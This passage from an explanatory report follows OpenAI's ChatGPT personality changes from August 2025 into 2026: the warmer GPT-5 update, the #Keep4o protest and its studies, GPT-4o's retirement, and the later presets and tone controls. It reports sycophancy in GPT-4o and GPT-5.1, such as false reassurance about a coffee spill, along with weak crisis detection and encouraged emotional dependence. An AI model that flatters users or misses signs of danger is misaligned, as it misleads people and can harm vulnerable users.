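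He did not object to people using ChatGPT as a kind of therapist or life coach. He would be proud of the product if they were making progress toward their own goals and were more satisfied with their lives over the years, even if they relied on it heavily. He worried about people who felt better after each conversation but were "unknowingly nudged away" from their longer-term well-being, or who wanted to use ChatGPT less and felt unable to.

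This distinction is sensible and stricter than counting thumbs-up clicks or return visits, though it is hard to measure. Altman was hopeful partly because ChatGPT can ask users about progress on their short- and long-term goals. But people who don't know that the conversations are doing harm can't report it, and that was the case that worried him most.

At a dinner with reporters on August 14, Altman said that only "a very small percentage" of users had parasocial relationships with a model, or one-sided emotional bonds like those fans form with celebrities, but he gave no figure. When asked, he said he had felt "not an ounce" of grief over GPT-4o himself.

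### Warmth returns, and so do complaints

On August 12, Altman said OpenAI was working on a personality for GPT-5 that would be warmer than the current one "but not as annoying (to most users) as GPT-4o", BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models* reported. OpenAI released the update three days later. It said on X that the changes were subtle and that users would notice "small, genuine touches" such as "Good question". It also said internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy compared with the previous GPT-5 personality.

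OpenAI published no scores this time and did not say which tests it had used. The claim may well be true, but outsiders cannot check it, and retraining models to sound warmer made them more sycophantic in the Oxford experiments.

OpenAI's tests also had gaps, because a model could pass its sycophancy tests in August and still respond badly to vulnerable people. In October, OpenAI ran two new evaluations on the August 15 model. According to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the model gave acceptable replies in only 50.7% of cases testing for encouragement of unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT, and in only 27.3% of cases testing for unsafe replies to people with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. OpenAI had built these tests from cases its models handled badly, so the failure rates are a poor guide to ordinary conversations. The results also don't show that the added warmth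 was at fault, because the addendum has no scores for the colder launch version.

Users who liked the colder version objected immediately. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update* quotes Mark Valorian, who wanted ChatGPT to "dispense information parsimoniously" and asked OpenAI not to make a "silent majority" suffer because of a vocal minority. Another X user, Gosucoder, complained that the update favored people who become attached to AI over those who use it as a tool.

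Valorian had no more evidence of a majority than the people who wanted GPT-4o back, but his complaint was reasonable because he had lost a default he liked after eight days. A developer in the forum thread *Mob Rule and Sycophancy* had become "quite attached" to GPT-5 during its first week and said its "clinical" manner had been transformative for their work. They were close to releasing a product that used GPT-5. They reported that "Great question!" had begun to appear in its responses, although OpenAI had announced the change for ChatGPT, and acknowledged that this might have been a one-off.

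The reactions to GPT-5 in August suggest that users' tastes really differed. People praised and condemned the launch version for the same plainness in the same week, and Surge AI's evaluators were almost evenly divided. Comparing April with August would be weaker evidence, because GPT-4o and GPT-5 were different models and OpenAI could simply have overcorrected. A slightly warmer default might have reduced the number of complaints, but no setting would have pleased both Valorian and the people mourning GPT-4o.

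Restoring GPT-4o helped the paying users who missed it and took nothing away from those who preferred GPT-5. But making GPT-5 warmer changed the default for everyone, including those who had preferred it as it was. Altman seems to have recognized this, since he said around the time of the update that users would soon be able to adjust ChatGPT's style themselves, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback*. Turley told Heath that he normally hated adding a setting "just because people can't agree on what they want", but that opinion was now polarized enough to justify one.

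## The campaign to keep GPT-4o, August 2025 to 2026

OpenAI gave paying users GPT-4o back within days of removing it, but the protest continued for more than a year. Users organized on X under the hashtag #Keep4o. At first they wanted the model restored. Later they objected to how OpenAI ran it, and after OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026, some asked the company to publish the model so they could run it themselves.

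For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 original posts with the hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026. They were in 38 languages and came from 6,270 accounts, an average of about ten posts each. ChatGPT had some 700 million weekly users when the campaign began, more than 100,000 for every account in Wu's collection. Most people who miss a chatbot never post about it under a hashtag, so there were certainly more unhappy users than accounts, but nobody can work out how many from these posts.

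### What the first protesters said they had lost

Lai (2026) studied the first wave most closely in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*. Lai used X's search service to collect 1,482 public English posts with the hashtag, posted by 381 accounts from August 6 to 14, 2025. Two researchers read every post and labeled it with whichever of ten categories applied.

About 27% of posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion. Some people had named their companion and believed it could not exist on another model. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one wrote. Another regretted not getting to say goodbye to "Hugh", a "best AI friend and emotional support cryptid".

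About 13% of posts expressed what Lai calls instrumental dependency, or reliance on the model as a tool. One person described GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and said losing it without notice was a huge blow. Some of these users also disliked GPT-5's manner. "I don't care if your new model is smarter," one wrote. "A lot of smart people are assholes." About 6% expressed both attachment and reliance.

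Lai's detailed counts suggest that the 27% figure is too low and that the 13% figure has less to do with work than it seems. The most common category, covering 33% of posts, is for people who treated the model as more than a tool and expected it to understand them. Lai's codebook lists this category under relationships, but the 27% total must exclude it, since the category alone is larger. Only 55 posts, or 3.7%, were labeled as productivity and automation. Most of the rest of the 13% appears to come from a category about feeling valued and understood, which the codebook lists under reliance on the tool.

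#### Loss of choice

Many people were also angry about how OpenAI had removed the model. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one wrote, calling this a basic right. Lai suspected that the loss of choice had turned private disappointment into a protest about rights, and tested the idea with lists of words. A program searched each post for three kinds of language:

- lost choice, such as "no option" or "forced"
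- rights, such as "consent" or "democracy"
- grief and attachment, such as "friend" or "soul"

Lai then compared the percentage of posts that used rights language among posts with and without the language of lost choice. The risk ratio is the first percentage divided by the second, so a ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Posts compared | Share with rights language | Risk ratio for rights language (95% interval) | Risk ratio for grief and attachment (95% interval) |
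|---|---|---|---|
| Any mention of lost choice, against none | 27.7% against 14.9% | 1.85 (1.28–2.68) | 1.44 (0.91–2.28) |
| Explicit or coercive wording, against all other posts | 30.6% against 14.9% | 2.05 (1.42–2.97) | 1.12 (0.64–1.96) |

Posts about lost choice were roughly twice as likely to mention rights, but not clearly more likely to mention grief, since both intervals for grief include 1. This fits what psychologists call reactance, the tendency to resist when someone takes away a freedom.

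The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Nearly all of the effect in the second row comes from 31 posts with coercive words such as "forced", 16 of which used rights language. Among the 41 posts that said more neutrally that users could no longer choose, 14.6% used rights language, about the same share as everywhere else. A single phrase may also have counted as both coercive and rights language, because "removed without consent" is on the coercive list and "consent" is on the rights list.

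The word lists also matched only about a tenth of the posts in which the human readers saw a loss of choice. Lai's published agreement figures imply that the readers saw it in roughly 45% of all posts, while the program flagged only about 80 posts. Most of the posts about lost choice were therefore counted in the comparison group. Lai considers the ratios coarse lower bounds, which would be right if the program had missed posts at random. But a post blunt enough to match one list may be longer or angrier than most, and so more likely to match another list.

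The intervals are probably too narrow because they are calculated as if each post were independent, when the ten most active accounts wrote 28% of the posts and one account wrote 79 of them. The abstract says that losing choice transformed individual grievances into collective protest, but the data show only that the two kinds of language tend to appear together, as Lai acknowledges in the body of the paper.

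The 45% figure may be more informative than the ratios. If it is right, more of these posts complained about losing a choice than expressed attachment, even including the category that Lai left out of the total. News coverage of people grieving for a chatbot described a real part of the protest, but probably not the largest.

### Other languages and later months

Lai read only English posts, and the mix may have been different elsewhere. Naito compared 74 Japanese and 76 English comments from August 8 and 9, more than 90% of them from X, and put each in one category. 78% of the Japanese comments and 38% of the English ones mainly expressed attachment. The English comments contained more insults, criticism of OpenAI's decisions, and jokes.

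A gap that large is unlikely to be chance, even with 150 comments, but its cause is uncertain. Naito attributes it to a stronger emphasis on relationships in Japanese culture, but the study did not test this. The people who discuss ChatGPT on X in Japan may also differ from those who do so in English. Naito and a GPT-5 model coded the comments and disagreed on 27 of them (18%), which Naito then settled. Naito reports a score of 0.82 for agreement "beyond chance", but 82% is the raw agreement. The corrected score should be nearer 0.7, which is still respectable.

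Wu's collection covers eight months and many languages. It was too large to read by hand, so Wu used GPT-4o mini to sort the 57,419 posts that were clear enough to interpret by main theme. The two most common themes were OpenAI's response and whether users could trust it (15.3%) and experiences with GPT-4o (14.9%). Another 10.9% of posts were about the campaign itself, 9.7% were about users' rights and AI governance, and only 2.3% discussed alternatives to GPT-4o. Nearly a quarter fitted no theme.

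About 40% of the posts gave a reason for keeping the model, and some gave two. Of the posts that gave a reason, 37% cited trust and an ongoing relationship, 31% cited GPT-4o's style and the quality of its answers, 29% cited users' rights, and 28% cited the lack of an equivalent. Only 11% cited personal support with work, study and other activities, including a shared history of working together.

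Nearly half of the posts made a specific demand:

| Demand | Share of the 27,560 posts that made a demand |
|---|---|
| Explain decisions and take responsibility for them | 46.3% |
| Restore or keep access to GPT-4o | 42.1% |
| Stop altering the model's behavior or switching models | 20.9% |
| Let users choose their model | 19.8% |
| Stop portraying its users as addicted or delusional | 12.9% |
| Recognize the rights and welfare of users or AI | 12.2% |
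| Give fair notice and adequate replacements | 11.6% |
| Preserve the model or allow independent use | 3.5% |
| Pay compensation or provide other redress | 1.1% |

The third demand refers mainly to a change OpenAI made in September 2025, when subscribers could use GPT-4o again. Nick Turley confirmed on September 27 that ChatGPT might switch to a reasoning model or GPT-5 when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics, whichever model the user had picked. OpenAI had announced this earlier in the month as a way to handle sensitive conversations better. But people who valued GPT-4o for emotional conversations were the most likely to trigger the switch, so they often lost the model when they most wanted it.

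Remarks by OpenAI staff help explain the complaint about how people portrayed GPT-4o's users. Wu quotes a November 6 post in which a member of the company's technical staff called GPT-4o insufficiently aligned and added, "I hope it dies soon." The post was later deleted.

Small differences between Wu's percentages mean little because Wu had not finished checking the classifications. In a sample of 200 posts, a human reader agreed moderately to substantially with a group of five AI models about the main reasons, but Wu had not yet checked the themes or demands this way.

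Wu tracked the number of posts over time but not their content. Posting reached a peak in August 2025, rose again around later changes to the model, and was highest in February 2026, when OpenAI retired GPT-4o. The protesters may have moved from grief to arguments about governance during those months, but Wu's figures can't show whether they did. Nor can a comparison with Lai's figures, because the two studies defined their categories differently.

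### Whether the newer models lost empathy

Users often said that GPT-4o's successors lacked its empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested that claim by comparing GPT-4o with o4-mini, a small reasoning model, and GPT-5-mini. A clinical psychologist scripted 14 conversations, each with ten messages from a user seeking emotional support, for example after losing a job or while having suicidal thoughts. The researchers ran every conversation five times with each model, producing 2,100 answers. An automated judge scored each answer from 1 to 10 on several qualities.

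| Quality | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be due to chance, but the changes in the other two rows were real. GPT-5-mini was better at detecting that someone was in danger, but more likely to give advice that the scoring rules reserve for professionals. In the conversation about panic attacks, it scored 7.64 for advice safety, against 9.68 for GPT-4o.

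The averages don't show some serious failures. In a conversation with a 17-year-old who disclosed self-harm, GPT-4o's score for crisis detection fell to 3.6 in the second and third answers, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. In another, with a lonely retired person who came to depend on the chatbot, GPT-4o's score fell from 10 to 4 by the eighth answer as the signs of distress built up, while GPT-5-mini's hardly fell. Each result comes from only five runs, but the pattern held across both kinds of conversation in the study, mental health support and companionship.

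Keeman and Keeman go too far in concluding that the #Keep4o complaint was "misdiagnosed" and that users had noticed a change in how the models handled risk.

The study didn't test the model that most of the protesters were complaining about. Keeman and Keeman describe GPT-5-mini as the default for free users, but at launch those users got it only after reaching their limit on the main GPT-5. By the time GPT-4o was retired, the default was GPT-5.2. It is also unclear which version of GPT-4o they tested. They used the API, where the newest dated version is from November 2024, before the updates that shaped the GPT-4o people were campaigning to keep.

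The instructions given to the models may have hidden the difference the study was meant to detect. Every model received a system prompt to provide emotional support and to "be warm, helpful, and honest about your limitations". This could have made the models sound alike even if some were warmer than others by default. Users had complained about how GPT-5 sounded when nobody asked it to be warm.

An automated judge also scored everything, on a platform run by a company the first author founded. Keeman and Keeman disclose this and acknowledge that they had no human ratings for comparison and that nobody had independently validated the scoring. All three models had a median empathy score of 9 out of 10, which leaves little room for one to stand out. A rough calculation from the published figures rules out an advantage for GPT-4o of more than about 0.1 points, but only on this judge's scale.

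The judge also measured something narrower than what users said they missed. It scored how well an answer recognized and validated the user's feelings. A model could get a perfect score without GPT-4o's jokes, its enthusiasm for a story, or its months of shared history with a particular person, and a ten-message script can't contain any of these.

Keeman and Keeman suggest that GPT-4o seemed warmer because it was less consistent. People tend to remember the best moments of an experience, and an uneven model might produce more of them. But o4-mini's empathy scores varied more than GPT-4o's, and nobody campaigned to save o4-mini. They reply that few people used o4-mini for conversation. That may be true, but it leaves the theory with little support. They also suggest that users took GPT-4o's reluctance to give risky advice as a sign of care, which is plausible but also untested.

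Surge AI's blind comparison is better evidence about warmth because people judged full GPT-5 against GPT-4o. They preferred GPT-4o only slightly more often. Together, the two studies make it unlikely that GPT-5 was drastically less empathetic in a single conversation, but neither shows that nothing had changed for someone who had talked to GPT-4o for a year. Keeman and Keeman's results on crisis detection are more useful, since they suggest that the model people found most understanding was sometimes the worst at detecting that they were in danger.

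### The retirement

In November 2025, OpenAI still said it had no schedule for removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*. The article was about OpenAI's plan to withdraw the API version that matched ChatGPT's.

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13. This gave users 15 days' notice, though Altman had promised "plenty of notice" in August 2025. OpenAI said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its "conversational style and warmth". It said their feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which it described as having better personalities, giving more help with creative ideas, and letting users adjust the models' warmth and enthusiasm. The reason it gave for retiring old models was to concentrate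 on the ones most people used, and it did not mention safety as a reason.

Its main evidence was that "only 0.1% of users" were still choosing GPT-4o each day. Campaigners disputed what this meant. The Change.org petition *Save GPT-4o* objects that free users could not select the model and that ChatGPT kept switching subscribers to GPT-5, so they had to change back by hand.

The first objection is a good one, because if OpenAI divided by all its users, most of the people in the calculation could not choose GPT-4o. If 5% of users were paying for ChatGPT, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the option. A daily figure also leaves out people who used GPT-4o once or twice a week.

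The second objection is harder to assess, because OpenAI didn't say how it counted conversations that began with GPT-4o and switched to another model. GPT-4o was still a minority choice by any reasonable count, since even 2% would mean that only one in 50 paying users picked it on a typical day.

Every 100 million users in OpenAI's calculation would mean 100,000 people choosing GPT-4o each day, and ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users. That is many times the number of accounts that posted under the hashtag, so most people still using GPT-4o apparently didn't post under it.

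The announcement and the retirement produced more posts than the original removal had. The date made the loss worse for some people. In *Open Source GPT-4o Petition*, Damore (2026) wrote on February 14 that losing the model the day before Valentine's Day felt like "salt in an open wound". In the petition itself, *Open Source GPT-4o*, Damore presents the model as assistive technology for neurodivergent people and urges supporters to file disability rights complaints with the US Department of Justice. It had 1,234 signatures that day, so this petition, at least, had not become a mass movement.

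Some business and education customers could use GPT-4o inside custom GPTs until April 3, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. For everyone else, the API was the only official way to keep using it. Wu reports that on February 17 OpenAI also withdrew the API version that had tracked ChatGPT's, and that it never released a dated copy of that version. Only copies from 2024 remained, so someone who set up API access would get an older GPT-4o than the one they had been talking to.

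### The campaign after February 2026

After OpenAI retired GPT-4o, campaigners talked more about preserving it. They wanted OpenAI to release the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone with powerful enough computers could run it. Damore points out that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released the weights of its Grok-1 model in 2024.

The campaign was still active in October, when *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) reported that it was trending on X again. 量子位 (QbitAI), the Chinese technology outlet that published the article, was amused that people were still trying to save GPT-4o in the age of GPT-6. On October 7, a longtime supporter called BlueBeba had posted a proposal asking OpenAI for the finished model but not for its training data, methods or internal tools. BlueBeba compared this to keeping a cooked dish without asking for the recipe, and complained that OpenAI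 considered GPT-4o too outdated to offer but too valuable to give away.

OpenAI had already planned to shut down the earliest API version of GPT-4o, from May 2024, on October 23. On October 14, it announced that the last two dated versions would shut down on January 14, 2027. It lists GPT-6 Luna as the recommended replacement. On the same page, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline, but it doesn't explain there why GPT-4o gets only three. It says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown, but that option is for businesses, and individuals who miss GPT-4o as a companion are unlikely to buy it.

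By late 2026, the campaign had won six months of access for paying users and perhaps some influence over the personalities of later models, but not GPT-4o's permanent return or the release of its weights.

### Keeping old models or ending them

The best argument for keeping GPT-4o is that its users stood to lose far more than anyone else would gain. If 0.1% of users lose a model and the other 99.9% benefit, the losses outweigh the benefits when each person who loses it cares more than about a thousand times as much as each person who gains. The difference could be that large, because an old model hidden in a settings menu hardly affects most people, while some of the protesters had lost something they relied on every day. When OpenAI counted users in January, it didn't account for this difference.

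The number of complaints is not a reliable measure of how strongly people felt, though. Ten people wrote more than a quarter of the posts Lai studied, and someone who posts 79 times in nine days does not necessarily care 79 times as much as someone who posts once. The silence of most users is no easier to interpret, because some preferred the newer models, some never noticed the change, and some disliked it and left. Most usage moved to GPT-5.2 partly because it was the default.

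A count of users also leaves out OpenAI's costs. The company must keep computers running for each old model and check that the model still works with new features and safeguards. OpenAI hasn't published these costs, and Turley said in August that cost was not why it removed GPT-4o. But the list of models to keep would grow. By 2026 a petition called *OpenAI: Preserve Legacy GPT Models by Open-Sourcing GPT-4o and GPT-5.1* was asking the company to preserve GPT-5.1 too, though that model was less than a year old. If every default model wins some devoted users, OpenAI will have to either keep all of those models or face similar campaigns when it removes them.

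The safety argument for ending GPT-4o is stronger than the cost argument, even though OpenAI didn't make it in January. GPT-4o flattered users more than GPT-5 in both OpenAI's and Surge AI's tests, and it was worse at noticing a crisis in Keeman and Keeman's. Lawsuits allege much graver harm. But GPT-4o gave safer advice than GPT-5-mini, and most of the people who loved it were presumably not in danger. OpenAI also kept selling GPT-4o to developers, which suggests that it did not consider the model too dangerous to run, although developers can add their own safeguards.

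Releasing GPT-4o's weights would satisfy the campaigners and spare OpenAI the expense of running the model, but it would be irreversible. OpenAI could not withdraw copies from other people's computers the way it withdrew the April 2025 update. It also could not switch a distressed user to a safer model partway through a conversation.

Researchers have suggested less drastic ways to retire a model. Naito recommends gradual rollouts and a period in which the old and new models overlap. Lai suggests archives, optional access to older models, and ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new model. OpenAI did in effect provide an overlap, since subscribers had both GPT-4o and its successors for six months. Many people probably used that time to move on without complaint, which would help explain the 0.1%, but the protest still peaked at the end of it. OpenAI could easily have given more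 notice, which would have kept Altman's promise, but for someone who believed that Rui existed only on GPT-4o, it would only have delayed the loss.

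## Letting users choose: presets and tone settings from November 2025

For people who missed GPT-4o, OpenAI offered controls that could make its newer models friendlier. In February 2025, Joanne Jang of its model behavior team told The Verge, in a discussion of how ChatGPT handles controversial questions, that OpenAI could not create one model with standards of behavior "that everyone in the world will love". The same is true of tone. OpenAI promised a choice of personalities after the flattering update in April, released four presets in August, and made choice a main theme of GPT-5.1 in November.

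### From four presets to eight

The August presets came out with GPT-5 and at first worked only in text chats. OpenAI's release note, reprinted by Devicebase, describes Cynic as sarcastic and dry, Robot as precise and emotionless, Listener as warm and laid-back, and Nerd as playful and curious. With Listener, OpenAI was already offering a warmer GPT-5 when people began calling the new model cold. Many of them may not have known about it, and a preset could not bring back GPT-4o.

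On November 12, the company expanded the menu to eight options, which it listed in OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025).

| Option | Name in August | Style |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Default | Balanced |
| Friendly | Listener | Warm and chatty |
| Efficient | Robot | Concise and plain |
| Cynical | Cynic | Sarcastic and dry |
| Nerdy | Nerd | Exploratory and enthusiastic |
| Professional | (new) | Polished and precise |
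| Candid | (new) | Direct and encouraging |
| Quirky | (new) | Playful and imaginative |

The Friendly and Efficient presets were updated and renamed versions of Listener and Robot, though Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) counted them as additions. Cynical and Nerdy behaved as before.

A user's choice now applied to every chat, including ones already under way. According to OpenAI's help page as of June 2026, a preset changes how ChatGPT communicates but not its abilities or safety rules. It also isn't supposed to affect things the user asks ChatGPT to write, so a user who picked Cynical should not get a sarcastic résumé. Saved memories can weaken a preset, so someone who picks Quirky but once told ChatGPT to be serious may notice little difference. By June 2026, Nerdy was no longer on the list, after its training had side effects in later models.

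These settings depend on the model following instructions about style, which earlier models did unreliably. In *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*, Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, acknowledged that users might ban em dashes and still get them, or define a personality that drifted during a conversation. OpenAI demonstrated GPT-5.1's improvement by telling it and GPT-5 to always answer in six words. GPT-5 agreed but then answered a question about summer travel with a whole paragraph, while GPT-5.1 kept to six words every time.

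### A warmer default

OpenAI also made the default warmer. In the OpenAI Podcast's *Shaping Model Behavior in GPT-5.1* (2025), Laurentia Romaniuk, a product manager who works on model behavior, said GPT-5's wording was only one reason people had found it cold. She said ChatGPT had also retained too little of a conversation, so after ten turns it might forget that the user was having a bad day. The router could also change models at a bad moment. For example, if the user mentioned a cancer diagnosis, it might switch to a Thinking model, which would give a clinical answer.

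Friendlier phrases would not fix either problem. OpenAI said it had changed how much of the conversation ChatGPT retained, so some of GPT-5.1's warmth may have come from better recall.

OpenAI illustrated the new tone by publishing both models' answers to a user who felt stressed and wanted relaxation tips. GPT-5 opened with a neutral sentence and gave 11 tips, grouped mostly by how long they would take. GPT-5.1 Instant began "I've got you, Ron" and called the stress "totally normal, especially with everything you've got going on lately". It then gave six tips, grouped by how Ron might be feeling.

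Each of those six tips has a close counterpart in GPT-5's answer, such as slow breathing, calm music, a walk or a warm shower. Both models used bullet points under headings with emoji, so OpenAI had changed the warmth much more than the advice or the formatting. A shorter list may also be easier on someone who is stressed. But Ron had not given his name or mentioned any recent events in his message, so the model was presumably using information from memory or earlier chats. Without that information, "everything you've got going on lately" would be a guess that made the model sound as if it knew him.

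Another pair of answers is more worrying. A user had spilled coffee on themselves before a meeting and asked whether everyone thought they were an idiot. GPT-5 replied that most people "probably didn't think that". GPT-5.1 Thinking replied "no, they didn't", adding that such moments make people more likable and that anyone who noticed probably respected the user for carrying on.

GPT-5's reply was also comforting, but it included a "probably" that GPT-5.1's left out. GPT-5.1 had no evidence of what the people in the meeting thought, so its reply was mildly sycophantic, and OpenAI had chosen that reply to advertise the new tone. False certainty about spilled coffee does little harm, but it could do a lot if someone asked whether their chest pain was nothing.

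The answer also fits poorly with the version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) published two weeks earlier. OpenAI wanted "frank, genuine friendliness" that avoided "lapsing into therapy speak", but GPT-5.1 offered to "coach" the user and told them that their brain "catastrophizes a tiny mishap into a character flaw".

### "Code Orange"

OpenAI was under commercial pressure when it released GPT-5.1. In October 2025, Nick Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees, according to four employees who described it to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. He wrote that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Since hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT each day, that meant at least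 10 million more.

OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson Hannah Wong told the Times that the company was building ChatGPT "to help users thrive and reach their goals".

The growth target and Wong's description are compatible. But the daily count includes both people who come back because ChatGPT helped with a tax return and people who come back because they have stopped calling their friends, so OpenAI can't tell from the count alone which kind of use is growing.

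After GPT-5's release, OpenAI's safety staff also analyzed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which would be about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users. A company serious about healthy engagement could set a goal for that number alongside its growth target. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report only one of the memo's goals, so it may have included such a goal too.

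The timing suggests that the Code Orange was not the only reason OpenAI made GPT-5.1 warmer. The company had already made GPT-5 warmer in August, and it had promised a choice of personalities in the spring. A model released on November 12 was also probably well into development by October. The Code Orange may still have affected how warm OpenAI made the model or how quickly it was released. Many users were also asking for warmth, so OpenAI could please them and pursue its growth target with the same change.

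Sam Altman gave a different reason for the timing. In mid-October he said OpenAI could make ChatGPT friendlier again because it had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues".

### The December controls

When it launched GPT-5.1, OpenAI began testing finer controls with a limited number of users, who could adjust how concise, warm and easy to scan the answers were, and how often ChatGPT used emoji. ChatGPT could also offer to update these preferences when a user repeatedly asked for a certain style.

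On December 19, OpenAI released four controls, which it calls characteristics. Each can be set to more, default or less. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* explains what they do.

| Control | More | Less |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | Kinder, more sincere and friendly | Emotionally neutral, at the same length |
| Enthusiastic | More excitement and curiosity | Calmer and more objective, at the same length |
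| Headers & Lists | More headers, lists and tables where they help | More paragraphs |
| Emoji | Slightly more | A few in chatty replies, none in informational ones |

These settings work alongside the presets, so a user can choose Professional and still ask for more warmth. In OpenAI's example about preparing for a job interview, the warmer answer begins "You've got this", while the less warm one starts with company research and practiced answers.

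The controls came out eight days after GPT-5.2, and Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* noted that some users were already complaining about the new model's tone.

Users still could not turn emoji off entirely, according to Mashable's *ChatGPT update lets users customize a warmer and more enthusiastic bot*. Even the lowest setting allows a few in casual conversation, so someone who never wanted to see one had to write a custom instruction and hope the model followed it.

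The controls were also coarse. The reviewer in TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new personality settings let you pick the vibe* would have preferred sliders for warmth and enthusiasm. "More" and "less" are presumably relative to the default, so if OpenAI makes the default warmer, an account set to "less" may become warmer too without its owner changing anything.

The December controls had no setting for length, although OpenAI had tested one for conciseness in November. OpenAI designed the lower warmth and enthusiasm settings to keep answers the same length, so users who wanted shorter answers had to choose the Efficient preset or write an instruction.

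### Why the more popular default can be worse

Settings help only the people who use them, so the default still matters. An A/B test tends to favor the version that more people prefer, but that version can leave users less satisfied on average.

In an invented example, 60 of 100 users prefer warm answers and 40 prefer plain ones. An answer in the style a user prefers is worth 1 to them. Those who prefer warmth don't mind plain answers much and value them at 0.6, while those who prefer plain answers find warm ones grating and value them at 0.2.

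| Default | Value to the 60 who prefer warm | Value to the 40 who prefer plain | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 1 | 0.2 | 0.68 |
| Plain | 0.6 | 1 | 0.76 |

Warm wins a vote by 60 to 40, but plain has the higher average. The vote counts everyone's preference once, however strong it is.

If everyone with the wrong default changed it, the average would be 1 whichever default OpenAI chose. But suppose only a tenth of them do. With a warm default, four of the 40 people who prefer plain answers switch, and the average becomes

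(60 × 1 + 4 × 1 + 36 × 0.2) / 100 = 0.712.

That is still lower than a plain default would score if nobody opened the settings. To reach 0.76, a quarter of the people with the wrong default would have to switch. If people also switched away from a plain default at the same rate, the plain default would score higher until everyone had the style they wanted.

Different numbers can reverse the result. If the people who prefer warmth also valued the wrong style at 0.2, a plain default would average only 0.52, and the majority's choice would be the better default. With a 60–40 split, the minority's choice is better when each minority member loses more than 1.5 times as much from the wrong style as each majority member does.

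When opinion is more evenly divided, a smaller difference in strength of feeling can make the minority's choice the better default. Surge AI's evaluators preferred GPT-4o to GPT-5 by 48% to 43%. GPT-5 would still be the better default if those who preferred it lost about 12% more from getting the wrong model than those who preferred GPT-4o. Surge AI compared whole models, though, so these preferences reflect much more than warmth.

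When OpenAI announced the presets and controls, it did not say how many people changed the default. The two OpenAI employees on the podcast don't represent users in general, but they used the settings very differently. One kept the default because "it's what we train". The other switched every second day, partly for work, and most enjoyed combining Nerdy with the manner of someone from rural Alberta.

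ChatGPT's offers to update a user's preferences could help, because they reach people who would never look for the menu. In the example, where a tenth of people switch, the offers could make that share much higher.

### How tastes differ, and how to train for them

Simo said, based on OpenAI's user research, that some people want extremely direct and neutral answers and others want empathy and conversation, but most want both at different times. They may want more empathy when discussing health or a relationship, and more directness when searching for information. The example doesn't account for this, because it assumes that each person always wants the same style. Simo gave no figures, so it isn't clear how large each group is.

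If she is right, many users will sometimes find a fixed preset unsuited to the conversation. The employee who liked the Albertan manner didn't like it as much when ChatGPT put "howdy" in a professional document. OpenAI wants the default to adapt to the subject, which would help people whose tastes vary with it. It would help someone like Mark Valorian less, since he objected to the warmer GPT-5 in August.

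Surge AI's nearly even vote could mean that people had fixed, opposite tastes or that their preferences depended on the conversation. Its evaluators held fewer than two conversations each on average, which is too few to distinguish these explanations. A better study would have the same people compare answers across many subjects and measure how consistent each person's preferences were.

Two comments under Simo's post suggest that at least some of the disagreement comes from different people wanting different things. One reader called ChatGPT "the Hobbes to my Calvin" and said its friendship had strengthened their relationships with other people. Another did not compare AI to a human relationship, and wanted consistency from tools and pushback from humans.

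A standard reward model handles this disagreement badly because it gives an answer the same score whoever is asking. If it were trained on the 60–40 vote with the Bradley–Terry formula, it would score warm answers about 0.41 points higher than plain ones. A chatbot trained on those scores would become warmer with everyone, including the 40 people who hated the warm answers.

A developer can avoid this by including the user's preset or past preferences in the reward model's input. The reward model can then learn to score warm answers higher for users who chose Friendly and lower for those who chose Efficient. But each group supplies less training data than all users together, and habits learned for one preset may appear elsewhere.

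Removing a habit from the model altogether also takes it away from users who want it. Romaniuk gave the example of em dashes, which users could not have requested if OpenAI had trained its models never to use them. So a model that lets users choose needs to be able to write in styles that many of them dislike.

On the podcast, Christina Kim, a research lead in post-training at OpenAI, described her team's "user signals research", which trains reward models on data from ChatGPT's users. She hoped it would help models understand what people intend. That could make ChatGPT better at recognizing when someone wants comfort and when they want a quick answer. But users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed to ChatGPT's flattery in April, and a reward model that learns each person's tastes could also learn which users like flattery.

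### Whether users can choose flattery

Simo wrote that if she could edit her husband's traits, she might be tempted to make him always agree with her, and that this would clearly be a bad idea. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people who rated flattering replies highly often thought the chatbot was objective. If they could choose a personality, they might pick the most flattering one and believe it was the wisest.

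The usual reply is that a company can let users adjust tone while keeping honesty fixed. A doctor can deliver the same diagnosis gently or bluntly. OpenAI's Model Spec partly follows this approach by giving each of its instructions a level of authority:

- **Root:** nobody can override these rules in a conversation.
- **System and developer:** OpenAI can override the system rules, and businesses that build on its models can also override the developer ones.
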